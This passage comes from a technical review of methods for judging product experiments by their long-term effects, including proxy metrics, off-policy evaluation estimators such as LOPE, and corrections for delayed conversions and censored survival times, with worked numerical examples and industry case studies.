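*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) combines three checks into a reliability score between 0 and 1. The correlation between the effects on the proxy and the effects on the outcome counts for 60%. The share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign counts for 20%. The last 20% depends on how often the proxy moves in the right direction within groups of users, such as new or highly active ones. This check helps because a proxy can seem reliable on average but be misleading for some users.

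The main test of the score is much weaker than it looks. Amudala randomly divided one advertising trial with 14 million observations into 50 "experiments". All 50 tested the same advertising, so their true effects are essentially the same. The correlation of 0.42 between visits and purchases must therefore come almost entirely from shared noise. The perfect agreement in sign is unsurprising, since the advertising raised both outcomes in the full trial. On this dataset and a smaller one, the score picked the same proxy as correlation alone.

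### Testing launch rules on 123 past experiments

A team may care more about making good decisions with a proxy than about estimating its alignment. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates the whole launch rule by how much the target outcome would have improved if the company had used the rule to decide all its past tests.

Adding up the estimated effects of the arms that the rule would have launched overstates their total effect because of the winner's curse. This happens even if the rule looks only at the proxy, because the proxy and outcome estimates share noise. If the news site runs 100 of the tests in the table above and launches every headline that appears to raise clicks, the launches will appear to add 4.4 percentage points to the return rate on average, but will actually lower it by 1.1 points.

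Cross-validation removes this error. The analyst divides the users in each test into, say, ten parts, applies the rule to nine of them, and measures the launched arm's effect on the target outcome in the tenth. The analyst repeats this with each part left out in turn. For the headline rule, the average estimate would be a loss of 1.05 points. This differs slightly from the true loss of 1.1 because the rule is applied to only 90% of the data.

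Chou and colleagues applied the method to 123 Netflix tests of features such as recommendation algorithms. They compared the existing rule, which required a significant gain in an older proxy, with two alternatives based on a new proxy. They recommended launching the arm with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided either proxy shows a significant gain. This rule would have increased the total improvement in the target outcome by about 33%.

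The uncorrected calculation also put the recommended rule far ahead of one that used only the new proxy, but cross-validation showed little difference between them.

Netflix adopted the rule. The evidence for the 33% gain is suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The researchers had also tried several other rules on the same tests, which may make the best ones look better than they are. They argue that the possible gain was large and switching took little effort, which seems a reasonable basis for the decision.

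### Can the noise help?

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that removing correlated noise, which is usually treated as contamination, can make the choice of proxy worse. A team choosing a proxy needs to rank the candidates correctly, and a more accurate estimate for each one doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target outcome and proxy B has 0.8. A is also more closely related to the outcome across users, so its noise covariance is 1.0 and B's is 0.4. The observed covariances average 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise covariances recovers the true values but shrinks the gap to 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so the team would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A above B as reliably as before.

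This argument only holds if the noise favours the better proxies. Provenzano checked this with 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the fashion retailer Zalando, where the target was profit during the test and the following four weeks. Provenzano split the customers into halves to measure true alignment without shared noise. The candidates' ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranking by noise correlation alone.

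In a simulation based on these data, the uncorrected correlation ordered 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 73% for a slope with the noise covariance removed and 64% for a more aggressive correction. The best method, at 85%, corrected for the proxy's own noise but not for the shared noise. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulation, the uncorrected correlation fell to 60%, and nearly all the corrected methods did better.

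The target outcome at Zalando was so noisy that only about 10% of the variation in its estimated effects reflected true differences between changes. Provenzano puts this share above 97% in the simulations that Bibaut and colleagues used to test their corrections. With a target as noisy as Zalando's, removing the noise covariance from the slope didn't improve the ranking even with 1,000 experiments. When Provenzano raised the true share to 60%, the same correction improved the ranking with 262 experiments.

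The evidence comes from one company, and many of the 69 candidates are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14, the correlation was 0.50, and its confidence interval included zero. When Provenzano ranked the proxies on half the experiments and tested them on the rest, the methods performed in nearly the order that the simulation predicted, but no individual method differed significantly from the uncorrected one.

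The result also wouldn't help the news site, where the noise is positive and the true relationship is negative. Provenzano accepts that the corrections are right in such cases and recommends the split-half check to tell which case applies. A team with a small archive and a positive result has some reason to leave the shared noise in when it ranks proxies. It should still remove the noise when it predicts the size of an effect or evaluates a launch rule. At Zalando, using the same customers for the decision and its evaluation raised the uncorrected method's score from 0.25 to 0.56.

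### When the next experiment is different

Even a perfectly estimated relationship between a proxy and a long-term outcome may not hold for kinds of change that the past experiments didn't test. Suppose the news site applies its headline slope of −0.50 to a technical improvement that makes pages load faster and adds 0.02 clicks per user. The site would predict a fall of 0.01 in the return rate and might reject a change that readers like.

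The workshop's participants generally agreed that a proxy works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. A proxy learned from notification tests could be very misleading for tests of a ranking algorithm, and even for notifications it can become outdated as the tests change. At least one participant thought that broader metrics could work across classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest asking whether the changes work through the same mechanism, such as helping users find articles they value.

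A team can also break the relationship by optimizing the proxy directly. One participant described a platform where changes that raise engagement on day 7 have also tended to raise it on day 60. A team told to improve day-7 engagement could send everyone a notification every seven days. People may have returned on day 7 in the earlier experiments because the product had improved, but a notification can bring them back that day without giving them a reason to be there on day 60.

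This is a form of Goodhart's law. Better statistical analysis of the old experiments can't detect it, because none of them tested weekly notifications. The platform would have to follow some of the new experiments to day 60 to find out whether the proxy still works.

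## How can long-term value be estimated without waiting for it?

Following every new experiment to day 60 takes too long for most launch decisions. An operator that has to decide sooner can choose between two flawed estimators. The first is the surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from the new policy's early signals. It is precise, as Athey and colleagues found in the job-training study, but it is biased when surrogacy fails. In the headline example, it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

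The alternative is to apply IPS to an old log whose long-term outcomes have already arrived. This doesn't require surrogacy, and it is unbiased if the propensities are correct, but it can be very noisy. Suppose the news site chose at random among 100 headlines last year, and 60% of readers came back the next month. To evaluate the policy that always shows one particular headline, IPS gives a weight of 100 to the 1% of rows with that headline. With 10,000 rows, the 95% margin of error is about 0.15, three times the 0.05 by which clickbait lowers the return rate. A doubly robust estimate only reduces it to roughly 0.10, because its variance includes the term

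$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,a)^2\,\sigma^2(x,a)\big]$$

where σ² is the variation in the outcome among similar users who received the same action. Whether a given reader returns is largely chance, and no reward model can remove that.

### Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation

Saito and colleagues developed Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation (LOPE) to combine the two approaches. They start with the expected long-term outcome of a user with context x who receives action a and then produces short-term signals s, and split it into two parts:

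$$q(x,a,s)=g(x,s)+h(x,a,s)$$

The surrogate effect g is the part of long-term value that the signals predict regardless of the action. The action effect h is the rest, and surrogacy is the special case where h is zero.

LOPE estimates the surrogate effect by reweighting the old log and the action effect with a regression model ĥ:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{LOPE}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w(x_i,s_i)\big(r_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big)+\hat h(x_i,\pi)\Big]$$

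Here r is the long-term outcome and ĥ(x, π) is the model's average prediction under the new policy. The formula looks like the doubly robust estimator, but its weight compares how often the two policies produce the same signals, rather than how often they choose the same action:

$$w(x,s)=\frac{\pi(s\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0(a\mid x,s)}\big[w(x,a)\big]$$

The analyst can compute w(x, s) using the expression on the right. This involves training a classifier to estimate the probability that the logging policy took each action, given a user's context and signals, and then averaging the ordinary weights over these probabilities. Data from a short trial of the new policy can make the classifier more accurate.

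Suppose that last year the news site showed half its readers plain headlines and the other half clickbait, and recorded who returned. To evaluate the policy "always clickbait", IPS gives a row a weight of 2 if the reader saw clickbait and 0 otherwise. A heavy reader who clicked had seen clickbait with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60) = 0.54, so LOPE gives that row a weight of 2 × 0.54 = 1.08. All of LOPE's weights lie between 0.86 and 1.2, so every row contributes to the estimate.

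If the regression model did not use the headline, LOPE would estimate a return rate of about 0.625, the log's average, when the true rate under the new policy is 0.60. If the model has learned that clickbait lowers the return rate by 0.05, the estimate is correct. The model can be wrong about the overall return rate, as long as it gets the difference in return rates between the headlines right.

Saito and colleagues prove that LOPE is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or the model correctly predicts the differences between actions for users with the same context and signals. But their proof requires the model's error to be the same for every action. Under surrogacy, this is true only if the model also finds no action effect, so the proof depends on the model in both cases. In the headline example, about half of any error in the estimated harm carries over into the estimated return rate.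 If clickbait did no direct harm but the model put the harm at 0.05, LOPE would underestimate the return rate by about 0.025. A doubly robust estimate with correct propensities would not have this bias.

In exchange, LOPE's weights vary less. The reduction in their variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{var}\big(w(x,a)\mid x,s\big)\big]$$

which is never negative. In the example, the variance of the weights falls from 1 to 0.01. The reduction is smaller when the signals reveal which action the user received.

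Less variable weights don't guarantee a more precise estimate, because the regression has to estimate the action effect from the same noisy outcomes. With only two headlines, that estimate depends almost entirely on the difference in return rates between the two groups, so LOPE is about as noisy as the doubly robust estimator. LOPE helps more when there are many actions and the regression can pool information from similar ones.

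### Simulations and a test on a music service

Saito and colleagues first tested LOPE in a simulation with 30 actions and a moderate violation of surrogacy. With 200 rows, its mean squared error was 36% lower than that of the doubly robust estimator, whose estimates were noisy. With 1,000 rows, it was 71% lower than that of the surrogate method, whose bias didn't shrink as the data grew. When the long-term outcome was very noisy, LOPE picked the better of two policies 85% of the time, compared with 79% for IPS and the doubly robust estimator. When the policies were almost equally good, with values of 0.82 and 0.79, LOPE picked the better one 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the other two methods.

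LOPE can also guide the search for a new policy. With 500 rows, policies trained with LOPE had a long-term value about 60% higher than those trained with the doubly robust estimator.

The test on real data came from a music-streaming platform, presumably Spotify, where four of the five authors work. In May 2023, the platform showed about four million users recommendations from one of three policies for three weeks. The researchers used an older log and signals from the first week, such as streams, clicks and likes, to predict streaming in the third week. They then compared the predictions with the results of the full experiment. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths:

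| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 8.47 | 9.74 | 6.61 |
| Surrogate method | 8.32 | 9.57 | 6.48 |
| Doubly robust | 8.05 | 9.41 | 6.34 |
| LOPE | 7.00 | 8.62 | 5.72 |

LOPE's error was 8% to 13% lower than the doubly robust estimator's. (The paper reports 9.2% to 15% because it divides by LOPE's own error.) The gain was consistent across the three policies but far smaller than in the simulation. The surrogate method did about as well as the methods that don't need surrogacy, perhaps because more than 1,000 possible recommendations made the weights very noisy. Three weeks is also a short horizon, and Saito and colleagues suggest repeating the test with longer-term outcomes.

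### Discounts at The Boston Globe

Choosing a policy takes less accuracy than evaluating one, because it only requires knowing which action is better for each user. Yang, Eckles and colleagues use this in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) to relax the assumptions behind the surrogate index. They fill in the missing long-term outcomes with the index, then search for the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate of value. The search finds the best policy as long as the index ranks the actions correctly for each type of user. An index that overstates every benefit by 50% would still work, but the news site's click-based index would not.

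Yang and colleagues tested the method on digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018, the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. They were chosen at random, but with higher probabilities for those who seemed likely to cancel. The index used six months of payments and the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website to predict revenue. The resulting policy would have given a discount to 21% of subscribers. According to the index, the policy would raise revenue over three years by $40 per subscriber, with a 95% interval of $10 to $75.

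In a second experiment in 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers, the researchers kept some randomness in the policy to continue learning. They refitted it on many random resamples of the data and gave each subscriber an offer with a probability equal to the share of refits that recommended it. There were now six possible offers, including a gift card and a thank-you email. The policy that scored best on the index would have sent about a quarter of subscribers only the email, and its projected gain was $30 per subscriber. The researchers estimate the combined gain from the two experiments at $4–5 million over three years, but this figure also comes from the index.

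A stronger test used actual revenue over the 18 months after the first experiment. The index-based policy earned significantly more than offering no discounts, except when the index used only one month of signals. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the first month of data couldn't include subscribers' reactions to the price going back up. Policies chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not earn detectably more than offering no discounts.

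The index-based policy earned $8 less per subscriber than a policy trained on the true 18-month revenue, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. This suggests that using the index cost the newspaper little, although a loss of $24 would matter next to a projected gain of $40. The test was also fairly easy, since the 18-month revenue includes the six months used in the index.

Waiting for the true outcome may not produce a better policy. *Doing More with Less* argues that when the outcome is the sum of many purchases, unexplained differences between customers accumulate over time and can make it hard to tell which customers respond to an offer. An index built from short-term outcomes leaves out much of this noise.

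### Treatments that nobody has tried before

LOPE needs old data on the same or similar actions, whereas a surrogate index can evaluate a completely new action if that action affects the long-term outcome through the recorded signals. But the people in the old data often went on receiving other treatments, and *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can distort the index.

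Suppose each dollar a firm invests in a customer raises their spending by $1.00 this month and $0.50 next month, a total of $1.50. In the past, for each extra dollar a customer spent, the firm also invested another $0.40 the next month, which raised that month's spending by $0.40. In the old data, a customer who spends $1.00 more this month therefore spends $1.90 more over the two months. If a new treatment raises this month's spending by $1.00, an index fitted to these data will estimate its two-month effect as $1.90, even if no further investment follows.

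Battocchi and colleagues remove the effects of later treatments from the outcome. They estimate the effect of next month's investment on next month's spending, subtract it, and fit the index to what remains. With more than two periods, they start from the last one and work backwards. In the example, the adjusted index gives the correct $1.50.

The analyst has to record everything that influenced both the later investments and the outcome. Surrogacy must still hold, and comparability must hold too, but only for spending without further treatment. The estimate is then for the effect of a treatment that the firm gives only once.

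A recommender or a treatment plan keeps choosing actions. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, run such a policy for a short time, record what happens in the first h steps, and use old data to predict the rest. Their assumption is that people with the same first h steps can expect the same total reward afterwards under the new policy π as under the old policy π₀:

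$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t>h}r_t\;\Big|\;\text{first }h\text{ steps}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{t>h}r_t\;\Big|\;\text{first }h\text{ steps}\Big]$$

For example, an old drug might help 50% of patients within five days, and a new one 70%. The assumption holds if patients who improved by day five do equally well from then on with either drug. Standard surrogacy would require them to do equally well even if they stopped treatment.

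In a simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the new policy could use a type of drug that the old policy could not. After 2 of 20 steps, the method's estimates were off by 0.03 to 0.04, while the true difference between the policies was 0.17.

The results for a simulated HIV treatment were weaker. Nam and colleagues label the errors as mean squared errors, but they look like absolute errors because extrapolating the early rewards gave an error of about 404 when the true value was 405, as if the prediction had been close to zero. If they are absolute, the method's estimates were off by 68 to 72 after 10 of 200 steps and by 51 to 67 after 20. The old policy's value was 337, so assuming that the new policy had the same value would have given an error of 68.

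### Projecting behaviour forward

Another approach is to model how users move between states, such as active and lapsed, and use a short experiment to estimate how a new version changes these movements. Suppose that each week 10% of a site's active users lapse and 5% of its lapsed users return. In the long run, 5 / (5 + 10) = 33.3% of users are active. A new version cuts the weekly lapse rate to 8%. After one week, the active share has risen by only 0.7 percentage points, but if the new rates persist, it will eventually reach 5 / (5 + 8) = 38.5%, a gain of 5.1 points.

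This is a Markov model, in which a user's next state depends only on the current one. It fails if the recorded states omit something important, such as growing annoyance, or if the rates at which users move between states change over time. *Estimating Long-term Effects from Experimental Data* (2022) notes that weekly and seasonal patterns often violate the assumption of constant rates, and proposes a version that relaxes it. In simulations for *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), Huang, Wang and colleagues found that their projections became less accurate when they left out some relevant signals, and more robust when the experiment ran longer.

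If important states are hidden, an analyst could apply IPS to whole sequences of actions, but the noise grows exponentially with their length. Over ten visits, only one user in 1,024 would by chance have seen the clickbait headline every time. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, avoid this by estimating only the effect of a small change to the current policy. Their system at Uber estimates the long-term effect of late food deliveries on customers. Having more couriers available costs money immediately, but the company benefits only gradually from delivering orders on time.

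The method uses delays that have already happened. Let D be 1 if an order was late, e(X) the probability of a delay for an order with features X, such as its size and time of day, and Y a daily measure of the customer's activity. With n customers and T days, the estimated effect of a higher delay rate is

$$\hat\tau_K=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{\text{orders }(i,t)}\left(\frac{D_{it}}{e(X_{it})}-\frac{1-D_{it}}{1-e(X_{it})}\right)\sum_{k=0}^{K}Y_{i,t+k}$$

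The formula compares customers' activity over the K days after late deliveries with their activity over the K days after punctual ones. Adding up the daily differences gives the long-run effect because each day customers are still reacting to all their recent late deliveries. Suppose a late delivery reduces a customer's expected orders by 0.03 the next day, and the reduction shrinks by 10% each day after that. The total reduction is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 orders. A customer who normally orders every ten days would then order 0.3% less if the share of late deliveries rose by one percentage point. Setting K to 20 days captures 88% of the total reduction.

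The method doesn't require observing customers' beliefs or moods, but it does assume that delays are effectively random among orders with the same features and that their effects fade. If the effects fade exponentially, the error from stopping after K days shrinks exponentially as K grows. If a late delivery drives some customers away for good, the method will underestimate the damage. The Bing users who still hadn't returned to their old habits three months after a bug show that such effects can last. The estimate also applies only to small changes in the delay rate, because several delays in a row may have a different effect from the same number spread out.

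Uber's results are confidential, so Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery market, where it correctly predicted the outcome of long experiments. They built the simulator with delays that were random given the order's features and customer reactions that slowly faded, so the test can't show whether either assumption holds in a real market.

### Effects outside the data

All these methods learn about the long term from people whose later outcomes are already on record. No estimator can recover an action's direct long-term effect if nobody exposed to the action has been followed for that long. If the news site had never run clickbait before this month, LOPE would have no return visits from which to estimate its action effect. The surrogate methods could still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that clickbait does no harm beyond what the signals show.

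A policy that keeps acting after the data end creates a similar problem. Nam and colleagues describe two policies that lead through the same states until the last step, when one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing, so no one can distinguish them using data recorded before that step. As a more realistic case, *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites evidence that frequent prompts to exercise can make people more active at first, but later make them less active or lead them to quit the programme.

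At Pandora, the effect of extra ads kept growing for more than a year while the ads continued. A model fitted to the first month could have predicted that growth only if listeners' early behaviour already gave some sign of it.

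## How should rewards that have not yet arrived be handled?

Some target outcomes appear in the log if the operator waits. If a shopping app's target is purchases within 30 days of a notification, the operator will have a complete record after a month and needs no proxy. Until then the log is right-censored, and purchases that have not happened yet usually appear as zeros.

Treating these zeros as final can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy A converts 10% of users, 90% of them within a week, while policy B converts 12%, 60% of them within a week. A week after the notifications are sent, the log shows a conversion rate of 9.0% for A and 7.2% for B. A larger log would only make the operator more confident in the wrong policy. If a constant fraction of each policy's remaining converters buys each day, B overtakes A on about day 13 and leads by 10.1% to 9.9% after two weeks.

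Leaving out recent users who haven't bought would not solve the problem, because the only recent users left would be buyers. Gigli and Stella (2024) note that the log eventually records purchases but has no event for a decision not to buy. The operator could use only rows at least 30 days old, but the evaluation would then exclude the latest month and any action introduced during it.

### Dividing by the share that has arrived

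Let q(x, a) be the probability that a user with context x who receives action a eventually converts, and let F(u | x, a) be the share of those conversions that arrive within u days. The probability of seeing a conversion by day u is then

$$P(\text{converted by day }u\mid x,a)=q(x,a)\,F(u\mid x,a)$$

*TWICE* (Li, Sha et al., 2026) uses this relation to predict ad conversions at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The paper points out that an operator can't tell a low conversion rate from slow conversions using early labels alone. An operator who knows F from another source can divide the observed rate by it to get the eventual rate. In the example, this gives 9.0% / 0.9 = 10% for policy A and 7.2% / 0.6 = 12% for policy B, so B correctly ranks above A.

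The same correction fits into inverse propensity scoring (IPS). If row i is uᵢ days old and rᵢ is 1 when a conversion has arrived, the estimate becomes

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\frac{r_i}{F(u_i\mid x_i,a_i)}$$

The correction makes the estimate noisier. With 10,000 users on policy B, the 95% margin of error is 0.84 percentage points when the operator scales up the first week's conversions, compared with 0.64 points if all conversions had arrived. Very recent rows are of little use because F is close to zero, which gives each early conversion a very large weight.

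The operator also has to know the delay separately for each policy's actions. If the two policies have equal traffic, 74% of their combined conversions arrive in the first week. Dividing each policy's first-week rate by 74% gives 12.2% for A and 9.8% for B, which is the wrong order. Separate estimates also have to be reasonably accurate. Even if the operator has the right first-week share for A, the corrected rates come out in the right order only when the estimated share for B is below 72%.

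Such differences are common in advertising. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays at Google differ between advertisers, have long tails and can change over time. The wording of a message could also affect the delay. A discount that ends tonight makes people buy quickly or not at all, while a reminder about a holiday may lead to a booking three weeks later.

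The delays have to be estimated from older data, since every conversion in a week-old log took less than a week. Collecting all the conversions that arrive this week, including those from older clicks, avoids this problem, but the mix of delays then depends on changes in traffic. Suppose half of all conversions come in the same week as the click and half come a week later. With steady traffic, this week's arrivals are half fast and half slow. If traffic doubled this week, two thirds would be fast, even though users were converting no faster than before. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of conversions they expect from clicks of that age.

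### A joint model of conversion and delay

Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) estimates the conversion rate and the delay together, from advertising logs in which conversions can take up to a month. In its model, a user with features x, which can include the advertisement, eventually converts with probability p(x). For users who convert, the delay is exponentially distributed with rate λ(x), so the chance that it exceeds u days is exp(−λ(x)u).

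A row with a conversion after d days contributes the probability of converting times the density of that delay. A row that is u days old without a conversion could be from a user who will never convert or from one who will convert later. Multiplying over all rows gives the likelihood:

$$L=\prod_{\text{converted}}p_i\,\lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_i d_i}\;\prod_{\text{not yet}}\Big[(1-p_i)+p_i\,e^{-\lambda_i u_i}\Big]$$

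Training finds the parameters that maximize this product. Missing conversions don't have to be labeled as zeros, because the second factor allows for both users who will never convert and users who haven't converted yet. With policy B's figures, a user who hasn't bought after one day still has a 10.7% chance of converting later. That chance falls to 5.2% after a week and 0.3% after 30 days. Old unconverted rows therefore count almost fully as non-conversions, while new ones have little influence.

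The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm can fit such a model. It starts with a guess at the parameters and computes each unconverted user's chance of converting later. It then refits the conversion and delay models with these chances as partial labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A new log contains little information for separating how many users will eventually convert from how quickly they do so. After one day, 1.5% of policy B's users have converted. A policy that eventually converts only 6% of users, but does so twice as fast, would have converted 1.4% by then. Until older rows are available to distinguish the two, the model's estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the delay distribution.

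*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists the model's other assumptions: the conversion probability doesn't change over time, nobody converts after a fixed window, and a conversion is never undone. A returned purchase or a subscription cancelled during the trial period violates the last assumption. The paper also proposes a faster method, because Chapelle's likelihood is slow to maximise. The method first fits an ordinary regression that counts missing conversions as zeros, then finds the conversion probabilities that would produce that regression's results given the delays. For a single group of users whose rows are the same age, this is the same division as before, 7.2 / 0.6.

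Delays often don't follow an exponential distribution. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays are often periodic and that the shape of their distribution varies from one row to the next. Their model places a series of points along the time axis and learns from the features how likely a conversion is around each point. In their tests on real advertising data, it predicted conversions better than the exponential model.

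### Training on late conversions as they arrive

An advertising system that updates its model every hour can't repeatedly refit a month of data, so later methods change the weights or labels of the rows instead. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) gives each row a weight equal to the probability of its label in complete data divided by the probability of that label in the unfinished log. For policy B after a week, this is 0.12 / 0.072 = 1.67 for a conversion, the same 1 / 0.6 correction as before, and 0.88 / 0.928 = 0.95 for a row without one. Yasui and Fujita prove that training with the correct weights is consistent, meaning it approaches the right answer as the data grow. But the correct weights depend on the eventual conversion rate, which the system has to estimate first.

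Another approach, first proposed by Ktena and others and described in *Follow the Prophet* (2021), records every click as a non-conversion immediately. If a conversion arrives later, the system adds a second copy of the row with a positive label. For 1,000 of policy B's users, the stream eventually contains 1,000 negative rows and 120 positive ones, so 10.7% of rows are positive. Dividing the positive share by the negative share, 0.107 / 0.893, gives the true rate of 12%. On a day with unusually heavy traffic, however, the negatives arrive immediately and most of the positives come later, so the estimated rate falls even if the true rate hasn't changed.

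*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, 2019) compares five loss functions for training on data with delayed feedback, including Chapelle's. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* reports online results in which switching from the standard loss to Chapelle's raised relative cross-entropy from 7.8 to 12.1. Relative cross-entropy measures how much better a model's predictions are than always predicting the average rate.

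The original pipeline adds a second copy of an example only when the user converts, which distorts the mix of users in the training data. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) also feeds confirmed non-conversions back into training and adjusts the example weights to match. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a late conversion would have changed the model's parameters and applies that change without full retraining.

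Li and colleagues use each click once, after a short wait, to train the model's estimate of conversion rates. They use conversions that arrive later to train only the delay model. If recent clicks could also adjust the delay model, the system might treat a drop in early conversions as slower buying when fewer people were buying. In an A/B test on the advertising system of Kuaishou's app Kwai, the method raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, and the company then used it for all traffic.

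This is good evidence that the method helps place advertisements, but it doesn't show whether the method would rank two policies correctly. Li and colleagues estimate delays for broad groups, defined by features such as industry, device and type of conversion, and assume that delays are stable within each group. Two messages from the same advertiser could fall into one group and receive the same correction, like A and B with their common share of 74%. A sales promotion can also disrupt delays that are usually stable. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that the earlier methods often assume the same delay pattern in the training data and later traffic.

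### Evaluating a policy when some times are missing

According to *DMRL* (2026), this line of research mostly deals with yes-or-no conversions. Sometimes the target outcome is a length of time, such as how long a subscriber stays. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, adapt off-policy evaluation (OPE) to such outcomes. Let L be the true time until the event, such as a cancellation, and C the time at which observation ends. The log contains only

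$$T=\min(L,C),\qquad \delta=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }L\le C\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The flag δ records whether the event was observed. If a subscriber joined 40 days ago and hasn't cancelled, then T = 40 and δ = 0. The goal is to estimate the share of users who would last longer than t days under the new policy π.

An analyst who ignores the flag and treats T as the time of the event counts the subscriber who joined 40 days ago as lost on day 40. This makes a policy look worse than it is when the goal is longer subscriptions. The usual mistake in an advertising log, assuming that a missing event will never happen, has the same effect when the goal is conversions.

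The proof that the naive estimate is too low takes only a few steps. A user is still under observation and subscribed after t days only if both L and C exceed t. Write S(x, a, t) for the probability that L exceeds t, and G(t | x, a) for the probability that C does. If the two times are independent among users with the same context and action, the probabilities multiply, and the importance weights turn the average over the logging policy into one over π:

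$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}\{T>t\}\big]&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w\,S(x,a,t)\,G(t\mid x,a)\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[S(x,a,t)\,G(t\mid x,a)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The true value is the average of S, so the bias is the average of S × (G − 1), which can't be positive. A doubly robust estimator that ignores censoring has the same bias, because its reward model terms cancel on average.

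This can reverse a ranking. Suppose 80% of subscribers who get offer A stay longer than 90 days, against 75% for offer B. Offer A is newer, so only 60% of its subscribers joined more than 90 days before the log ends, compared with 90% for B. The naive estimates are 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% for A and 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% for B.

Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) removes the bias by dividing by G:

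$$\hat V_{\text{IPCW-IPS}}(\pi,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{T_i>t\}}{\hat G(t\mid x_i,a_i)}$$

Each offer A subscriber observed past day 90 counts as 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 subscribers, to account for similar people who were not observed for as long. The estimate is 48 / 0.6 = 80% for A and 67.5 / 0.9 = 75% for B. To estimate G, an analyst fits a survival model with the roles of event and censoring reversed, so that the end of observation is the event.

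Write Zᵢ for a row's corrected outcome, which is 1/Ĝ if the user was still subscribed and under observation after t days, and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust version adds a model Ŝ of survival:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPCW-DR}}(\pi,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat S(x_i,\pi,t)+w_i\big(Z_i-\hat S(x_i,a_i,t)\big)\Big]$$

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if the censoring model Ĝ is correct and either the propensities or the survival model is also correct. The term "doubly robust" therefore overstates its robustness here, since the estimator can be biased whenever Ĝ is wrong.

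Heavy censoring makes both estimators noisy. For users with the same context and action, the variance of the weighted outcome is S/G − S². With S = 0.8, the variance rises sixfold, from 0.16 when the log covers every user to day t (G = 1) to 0.96 when it covers half of them (G = 0.5).

Kubota and colleagues tested the estimators in simulations with ten actions, 500 to 10,000 rows, and censoring rates from 10% to 50%. The bias of the naive IPS and doubly robust estimators did not shrink as the log grew, while the errors of the corrected versions fell steadily. The naive estimates became much worse as censoring increased. Censoring in these simulations depended only on the recorded context and action, so the independence assumption held by design.

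### Starbucks offers

Their second test used customer data from the Starbucks app, with ten types of offer. The outcome was the time from receiving an offer to the customer's first purchase, with a limit of 120 hours, and shorter times were better. Real logs don't show how the same customer would have responded to the other nine offers, so the researchers fitted a flexible survival model to part of the data and used its predictions as the truth. They then cut some observation periods short at random, at rates that depended on the customer's age and income.

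Taking square roots of the published errors puts them in hours:

| Estimator | Typical error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| IPS | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Doubly robust | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| IPCW-IPS | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| IPCW-DR | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The correction reduced the error of the weighted estimators by about three quarters, even though the researchers deliberately left relevant information out of the fitted models. The naive estimates again underestimated the times, which here made the policy look better than it was.

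IPCW-DR helped much less with choosing a policy. Under a limit on spending, policies trained with it led to a first purchase after 38.2 hours on average, compared with 39.1 hours for those trained with the naive doubly robust estimator. The artificial censoring is probably the main reason the benefit was smaller. It depended on the customer but not on the offer, so it shortened the recorded times of all ten offers in much the same way for any given customer and rarely changed which one looked best. If observation had ended earlier for some offers than for others, as in the subscription example, the naive method would probably have chosen much worse policies.

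### When dissatisfied users disappear

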